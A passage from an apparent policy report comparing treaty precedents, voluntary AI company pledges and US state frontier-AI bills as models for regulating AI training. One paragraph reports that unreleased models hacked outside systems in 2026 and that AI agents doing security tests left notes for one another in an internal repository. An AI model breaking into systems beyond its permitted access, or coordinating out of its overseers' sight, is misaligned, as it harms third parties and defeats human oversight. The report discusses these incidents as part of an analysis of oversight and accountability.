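Countries choose which treaties to join, as Downs and colleagues stressed, and this makes every comparison between members and non-members doubtful. If only countries that have already given up a practice join a ban on it, members will comply better than non-members even though the treaty changed nothing. Conversely, if the governments with the worst records join to look respectable, a harmless treaty will appear to do damage, which may explain some of the results for the children's convention. Since almost every country belongs to that convention, researchers also have few non-members to compare with members.

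Scholars dispute how well statistical methods can correct for the fact that states choose which treaties to join. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that these were simply the governments already able to keep that promise. In their reply, *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accepted that states do not join at random but still found an effect when they compared similar countries.

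Studies of ratification delay have a related weakness. Governments avoid signing treaties they expect their parliaments to reject, so the observed delays understate how much an approval rule obstructs treaty-making. Haftel and Thompson got similar results from a second model that covered both signing and ratification, but no model can include treaties that negotiators never proposed.

An average across 53 treaties also doesn't show how any one rule worked. The histories of four agreements show this better, and the table compares them on the points that matter for a training standard. All four impose duties on testing, making or operating, as a training standard would, rather than only once a finished product is on sale.

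| | Nuclear test ban | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | Basel accords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | UN General Assembly, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament, 1992 | 24 countries and the European Community, 1987 | Bank supervisors of 12 countries, 1988 |
| Duty | No nuclear explosions | No developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons | Cut production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals | Hold enough capital against losses |
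| Trigger | Any nuclear explosion | Purpose; for industry, listed chemicals above set amounts | Listed chemicals | Being an internationally active bank |
| Who could block it | Any of 44 named states | No single state | States with over a third of world consumption | Any supervisor on the committee, since it works by consensus |
| Further law needed | National statutes | National criminal law and inspection rules | National limits on companies | National banking rules |
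| Who enforces it | Nobody yet | International inspectors and national courts | National agencies, backed by trade bans | National supervisors, under peer review |

### The nuclear test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so India was able to block the text there in August 1996. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by a vote of 158 to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have all ratified it, so any one of them can still block it.

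Under Article XIV, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty enters into force only after every state on a list has ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the list names the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had wanted a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, the three states with nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, but this brought the treaty no closer to entry into force because Tonga is not among the 44.

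Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. In 1999 the treaty got 48 votes in the US Senate, 19 short of the two thirds it needed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The drafters meant the rule to protect each state from being bound while its rivals stayed free, but in practice it lets each holdout cite another as a reason not to ratify.

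A little arithmetic shows how demanding such a list is. If each of the 44 had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all would do so is

0.98^44 ≈ 0.41

and at 95% each it falls to about 0.10. Now take a rule that any 65 ratifications are enough, and suppose that 160 states sign and that each has only an even chance of ratifying. The expected number is 80, and the chance of reaching 65 is above 99%. The difference comes entirely from counting states instead of naming them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI uses a count, and needs only five ratifications.

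The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect even though it has not entered into force. States carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and just over ten since, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the monitoring network, and over 90% of the network's 337 facilities are working, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. But the United States and Russia had stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature in 1996, so it may have recorded their restraint more than it caused it. The countries that tested in 1998 or later had never signed.

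Until the test ban treaty enters into force, nobody can send inspectors to a suspicious site, and no legal ban stops a government that changes its mind about testing. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume American nuclear tests. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has warned that one country's test could lead others to test (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The treaty's remedy for delay is a conference of the states that have ratified it. In one declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, these states regretted the lack of progress and asked the remaining nine to ratify.

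### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its implementing act

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after opening for signature. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. The United States had not yet ratified, and the treaty would start without an American seat on the governing council unless the Senate approved it by then.

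American chemical companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The industry's association, which supported ratification, warned of up to $600 million a year in lost exports. On 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect, the Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26. Because the convention needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, the Senate could not block it and was deciding only whether the United States would join or face the trade restrictions.

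US ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not bind American companies. The convention requires each state to prohibit its own people from doing what the treaty forbids, including by criminal law, and Congress passed the necessary act only in October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its rules for companies at the end of 1999, and inspectors did not begin visiting American chemical plants until 2000. The act also added two exceptions that do not appear in the convention. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

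The courts then narrowed the act further. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

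In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn Carol Anne Bond's conviction under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bond had spread toxic chemicals on things she expected her husband's lover to touch. The act covers the use of any toxic chemical for a purpose that is not peaceful, which, read literally, includes what Bond did. The majority read it more narrowly because punishing local assaults is ordinarily the states' job, and the Court will not assume that Congress meant to take it over unless the statute makes that clear. Three justices would have gone further and held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish conduct like Bond's under this treaty.

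The majority in *Bond* left standing *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to implement a valid treaty even through laws that it could not otherwise pass. An act on frontier AI would depend less on that precedent, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty. Training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, by companies that sell nationwide, are much more clearly interstate commerce than Bond's poisoning of a doorknob. *Medellín* is the bigger obstacle, because it means that Congress has to act at all. Bond's case is mainly a warning to drafters, who would do well to state which companies and which state laws the act affects.

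The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good international record, though destruction ran late. Inspectors verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, over 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after an already extended deadline. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without inspectors. Finke cites President Boris Yeltsin's admission that Russia had violated it.

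### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer but accepted no limits on the chemicals that caused it. They added limits in the Montreal Protocol, which they adopted on 16 September 1987. It required a freeze and then a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, by the end of the 1990s.

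The Montreal Protocol combined the two rules above by requiring eleven ratifications from states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. No single state was named as essential, but the treaty could not enter into force without most of the major users. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after adoption, compared with an average of 4.73 years in Mazzega's collection. The US Senate had consented by 83 votes to 0. American regulators could act at once because the Clean Air Act already gave them power over chemicals that threatened the ozone layer, and they published limits for companies in August 1988.

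Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later had to stop exporting to them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more of the market. These trade restrictions are the kind of enforcement that Hoffman and colleagues found effective, and unlike most penalties they fall hardest on countries that refuse to join. The restrictions alone did not persuade China and India, which joined in 1991 and 1992, only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

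Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment", which passes by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The change binds every member six months after notification, without ratification by national parliaments. At London in 1990, members turned the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Adding a new family of chemicals still takes an amendment, which each state must ratify. Members adopted one on hydrofluorocarbons at Kigali in 2016, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

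The Senate approved fairly modest limits in the Montreal Protocol, along with a procedure for making them stricter. But in 2006, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a later decision by the treaty's members on exemptions for a pesticide, methyl bromide. It treated the decision as a political commitment and said that making it law without Congress would raise constitutional problems. An AI treaty that let its members lower a compute threshold by vote would be legally safest in the United States if its text spelled out that procedure, as the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments to its limits, and if Congress told a regulator to follow the results.

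Countries have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals covered. How much of this the protocol caused is less clear than its reputation suggests. In 1997, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts were roughly those countries would have made out of self-interest. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes. But this argument covers only the first few years, and the trade measures and adjustments mattered more later, when the protocol came to require a complete phase-out and to include countries with no substitutes of their own.

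### The Basel accords

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses at foreign banks. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and its agreements have no legal force. In July 1988 it published a common rule that an internationally active bank should hold capital of at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary company loans would need $8 billion of its own funds to absorb losses. Government bonds of rich countries had a risk weight of zero, so banks needed no capital for them.

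Bank supervisors wrote the 1988 Basel Accord's minimum capital ratio into their national rules. American supervisors needed no new statute, because a 1983 act already required them to set minimum capital for banks. Other countries had an incentive to join, because the American and British authorities had agreed on a common capital standard in January 1987, and foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York or London could expect to face it. This helped to bring in Japan, whose large banks held little capital. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of the rule, though most had no seat on the Basel Committee.

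When countries write a non-binding agreement into national law, the law can differ from the agreement. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on stricter rules for banks, known as Basel III, and in 2012 it began to check whether members had written them into law correctly. Teams of supervisors from other countries compare the national rules with the agreed text, and the committee publishes a grade. In December 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades. One of the main reasons for the EU's grade was its exemption for banks' derivatives trades with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption and paid no fine.

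The last part of Basel III has moved more slowly. The committee agreed on it in December 2017 for application in 2022, then postponed it by a year during the pandemic. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023. After a long campaign by the banks, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said in September 2024 that a new proposal would raise capital requirements for the biggest banks by about 9%, down from 19% in the original. No legislature had voted on either figure, and when an agreement doesn't go through a legislature, companies lobby the regulator instead.

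The Basel Accords on bank capital are still the best evidence that an international agreement can become binding without a treaty. They worked because the regulators who negotiated them already had the legal power to implement them. Few governments have an AI regulator with comparable authority over training, so a similar agreement on AI would need domestic statutes first.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

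Finke sees AI as combining features of the dangers that earlier treaties dealt with. Like nuclear and biological weapons, it might kill very many people, and as with pollution, limiting it would mean giving up short-term economic gains. Finke thinks the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces under detailed inspection. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships that nobody had built yet, much as a compute limit would apply to future models. Several countries violated its spirit or its terms before Japan ended it by giving notice of withdrawal.

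Mauricio Baker's 2023 report on verification compares AI agreements with nuclear arms control. It concludes that, because frontier training depends on thousands of specialised chips, enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. The preparation needed is substantial. Inspectors would need ways to check hardware without exposing company secrets, and some kind of system would have to exist before governments urgently wanted one. States prepared in this way for the nuclear test ban, building its monitoring network before the treaty was in force.

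Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries whose oversight of AI meets a common standard, and that certified countries should refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries. The proposal combines import bans like Montreal's with Basel's method of leaving the rules to national regulators. It would be harder to enforce than Montreal's bans, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but often cannot tell from a product which model helped to design it.

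Finke's main objection to the ozone comparison is that AI development is fast and exponential, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. Governments working on ozone had time to start with a convention that only organised research and add limits two years later. For AI, Finke would put the limits in force from the start and negotiate later about when to relax them. But the Vienna Convention was easy to agree on because it required so little. Finke's approach loses that advantage, and governments would have to accept the burdensome part while they know least about the risk.

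The ratification figures support the worry about speed. Finke assumes that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months. Environmental treaties take an average of 4.73 years to go from adoption to entry into force, about eight times as long as that lead, and the Montreal Protocol took sixteen months, a little over twice as long. A threshold fixed at adoption could be badly out of date before it bound anyone, which makes a procedure like Montreal's adjustments more valuable for AI than it was for CFCs.

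Whether governments fear AI enough to accept a treaty is also disputed. Finke points out that states accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was a serious possibility, and assumes that the signatories of an AI treaty would feel the same about AI. As evidence, Finke cites a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, signed by leading figures in AI from the United States and China. Most of them were scientists and executives, who have no power to ratify a treaty. Finke adds that any government willing to negotiate a limit on AI would probably share their view, which is reasonable but leaves open how many governments would be willing.

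Finke also assumes, as the more pessimistic case, that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Hoffman and colleagues' evidence places a security treaty of that kind among those with no measurable effect. Some proposals would instead build the penalty into the hardware, giving each party a key without which the others' AI chips stop working. No earlier treaty has had an enforcement mechanism like that. If it could be built, it would answer the objection about compliance, but Spilker and Koubi's results suggest it would also make states much more reluctant to ratify.

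## What became of company pledges made with governments

A company pledge needs no ratification, so it avoids the delays that treaties face. AI companies have signed three major pledges with governments: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. None carries a penalty. President Joe Biden also issued an order that temporarily made part of the 2023 pledge a legal duty, and President Donald Trump's order of June 2026 invited companies to submit their models for review.

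| | White House commitments, 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | June 2026 order | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 16 companies | President Biden alone | 20 companies | President Trump; developers may take part | Six companies and President Trump |
| Duty on training | Protect unreleased model weights | Report on training runs, security and tests | Assess risks "as appropriate"; stop if they stay too high | None | Monitor models during training |
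| Trigger | A model stronger than existing ones | 10^26 operations | Matching the most advanced models | A classified test of hacking ability | Training or deploying frontier models |
| Who could block it | Any company, for itself | Congress, a court or the next president | Any company, for itself | Any developer, for itself | Any company, for itself |
| Further law needed | A statute or order | A Commerce Department rule | National statutes | A statute, for any duty | A statute or regulation |
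| Who enforces it | Nobody | Commerce Department, until January 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### The 2023 commitments and the order that followed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, labeling AI-generated audio and images, and protecting model weights. Most of these promises concern the finished product. Weight security comes closest to a training standard because it covers unreleased models.

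The Biden administration presented the pledge as a step towards law. In its announcement, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

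Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require information from industry, so President Biden did not need a vote in Congress. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. The order set no minimum level of security and no result that a model had to achieve. Companies therefore had to report on some of what they had promised, but they had no legal duty to do it well.

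In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from frontier AI developers. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, so the order's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The revocation left the companies' 2023 commitments in place, but nobody could enforce them.

### How far the companies kept the 2023 commitments

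Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. With sixteen companies, this gave 480 scores. Two researchers independently assigned each score, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

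Weight security had the worst results, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Amazon and Google were the only others to score, and they can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

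A score of zero does not prove that a company neglected security. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some signatories also do little model development themselves. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they make no models that produce either.

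The pattern still fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that good compliance can mean the agreement was easy to keep. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was already closer to the first group's ordinary business. Their study cannot show what any company would have done without signing, and they recommend that future pledges require companies to report on this.

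### The Seoul commitments and the missing frameworks

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

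On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also promised to define thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

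This is the strictest promise about training in the three pledges, because a company that keeps it may have to stop training a model. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached one.

Each signatory was also to publish a safety framework explaining its thresholds and how it would respond, by the next summit in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty have done so. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some accounts give eight because they also count IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

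Publishing a framework was easy, so it is more useful to look at what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met completely, and firm wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

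Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The paper combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median just by copying its competitors' best provisions.

The weakest provisions were those an outsider would need to tell whether a company had broken its pledge. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not say who would make those decisions. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

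Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, and an industry this young might be expected to score badly against nuclear power. They disclose that they helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. More basically, they scored the text of the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework can score higher than a careful company that writes little. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety report that its own framework called for.

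Some companies have also changed their promises. xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version. By then, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published its review panel's grades for AI companies. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

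The institute favours stricter rules than the companies do, but anyone can check its claim about wording because the companies' old and new frameworks are public. The claim also fits the prediction that companies would drop burdensome promises that carry no penalty for breaking them.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had hacked other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Seoul commitments describe roughly this kind of pause. But the companies may have acted out of concern for their reputations or legal liability, and no outside body confirmed that the new safeguards were good enough.

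### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The order, archived in AGORA as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to help decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set the limit at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

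The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for developing or releasing AI models. It says much less about training than Biden's order did, and the framework that followed moved the review even further from training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions. Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework.

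Nolan relied partly on an unnamed source because the administration decided not to publish the framework, although leading companies agreed to it at the White House in August. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, organised a letter asking for the framework's release. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write rules for frontier AI into law.

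Companies also had reason to doubt that the review was voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

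*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, also calls it de facto licensing. The Center's account is hostile to the administration, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the sequence of events supports its main point, that a company deciding whether to refuse a government request had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

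The pressure came from the US government's existing export control powers, whereas the EU's code of practice is backed by a statute. The American arrangement gives officials power over a model's release without a stated rule that a company could follow or challenge. It also has little effect on how companies train their models.

### What the White House Accord says

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, mentions training. The name reflects the administration's current use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. President Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. By then, reports of models breaking into outside systems had increased the pressure on the companies and the government to act.

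The Accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, "during training and deployment". They focus on hacking and on biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
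3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Banks and listed companies use similar arrangements, in which people who do not run an activity check those who do. The third layer is the weak point. Business Standard points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board.

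In Trump's AI safety pact, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the controls. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. Its author is a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that can make investors accept security conditions.

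The signatories do promise to carry out the controls and audits, though vaguely, writing near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The promise has no deadline or penalty, and it does not define an adequate control.

Agreements made by the author's former committee must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not enforceable, and whether it meets the other three requirements depends on details that its signatories had yet to settle.

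The Accord also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but does not specify who would do so, when, or which steps they would choose. Its supporters disagreed about its purpose on the day it was signed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

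Regular meetings between competitors also carry legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Rivals would face more risk by agreeing on a strict common training limit than by agreeing on audits. Unlike a pledge, a statute could remove that risk.

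### The deadlines announced in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, officials met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced dates for the companies' next steps. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

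The dates make the Accord easier to check. Either a company hired an auditor by 31 December or it did not, and few commitments in the original text could be checked that way. But hiring an auditor is only preparation for an audit, and the companies will write the standards their auditors apply. The statement sets no penalty for missing a date.

### What outsiders can learn about training

All the published audits face the same difficulty. A framework describes what a company intends to do, and a safety report usually appears with the finished model. Neither lets an outsider check whether the company tested the model halfway through training, or whether someone argued for stopping the run and was overruled. The company also decides what both documents include.

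The incidents of 2026 show how long conduct inside a company can stay hidden. OpenAI's security researchers traced one of them to early May, when AI agents working on security tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The company disclosed the resulting break-in in July and explained the agents' coordination in more detail in August, so someone auditing its public documents in June could not have learned of the incident. On the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times, rather than any disclosure the company had promised, revealed that OpenAI executives had reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

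Reviewers with access to a company could do better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grading vague commitments as written leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. It suggests turning each commitment into controls, specific steps that a reviewer can check. For instance, a promise to protect model weights could become a list of the people allowed to copy them and a log of every copy. The Accord's outside auditors could work this way if the companies gave them enough access. The public would still depend on the companies to publish the findings unless a law required them to.

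The LawAI research institute argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. It wants mandatory incident reporting and a government with the power to investigate serious incidents. Officials could then ask questions that a company had not chosen to answer, though these measures would not reveal ordinary training decisions.

### A first draft of law, or a way to put it off

Legislators can build on company pledges. Biden's order followed the 2023 commitments within about three months. The EU's code of practice now asks its signatories for the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and California law requires large frontier developers to publish them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the building blocks of a federal system. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell &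 Moring. A pledge can also show legislators that a duty is practical, because a company that has agreed to outside audits cannot easily argue that they are impossible.

Some signatories have asked for a law. After the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory evaluation, saying that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", according to the law firm Haug Partners. Such support helps a bill's sponsors, but it gives little indication of whether a company would accept a stricter duty than the one it has already taken on.

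The opposite view is that pledges delay legislation. The 2023 announcement promised bipartisan legislation, but more than three years later Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and the companies were back at the White House signing a text that the former investment negotiator considers less detailed than the first. On the same day, opponents blocked a cross-party AI bill in Congress. The timing does not show that the Accord caused the bill to fail, but the Accord gave anyone who wanted to wait a reason to do so.

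The Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in some respects, including its board committees and its explicit mention of training. It is harder to see it as a step toward binding law, because the 2023 text came with a promise of legislation, while the Accord says only that legislation may make sense at some point.

Writing a pledge into law can also weaken it. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a company with specific commitments risks more than one whose framework uses vague terms such as "as appropriate". Companies may promise less once their promises are legally binding, unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. The weaker pause commitments that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described are consistent with this, although competition would explain them equally well.

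In October 2026, the Trump administration created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even if the task force recommends such a requirement, Congress would have to pass a law to make it last.

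## Why some US state laws on frontier AI passed and others failed

Several US states have tried to require by law what AI companies voluntarily promised the White House they would do. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, while a bill in Utah and an earlier one in California failed. The four states are easy to compare because in each one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, and a simple majority could pass an ordinary bill, with no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule. The obstacles were governors and, in Utah, pressure from the federal government.

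### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and models made by heavily modifying them. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, would have regulated training more extensively than any state law enacted since.

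Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, including by well-resourced hackers, and be able to promptly stop both its training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to adopt a safety plan and publish it with any secrets removed. The plan had to let an outsider tell whether the company was following it. Many of the frameworks companies wrote after the Seoul summit would probably fail this test.

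After building the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

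The bill would have let California's attorney general sue for damages, a court order or a fine. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, but only if the violation caused harm or theft or put public safety at imminent risk. Since a covered model cost at least $100 million to train, these caps would have started at $10 million and $30 million. A court would have judged whether the developer took "reasonable care", partly by comparing its safety plan with those of its competitors.

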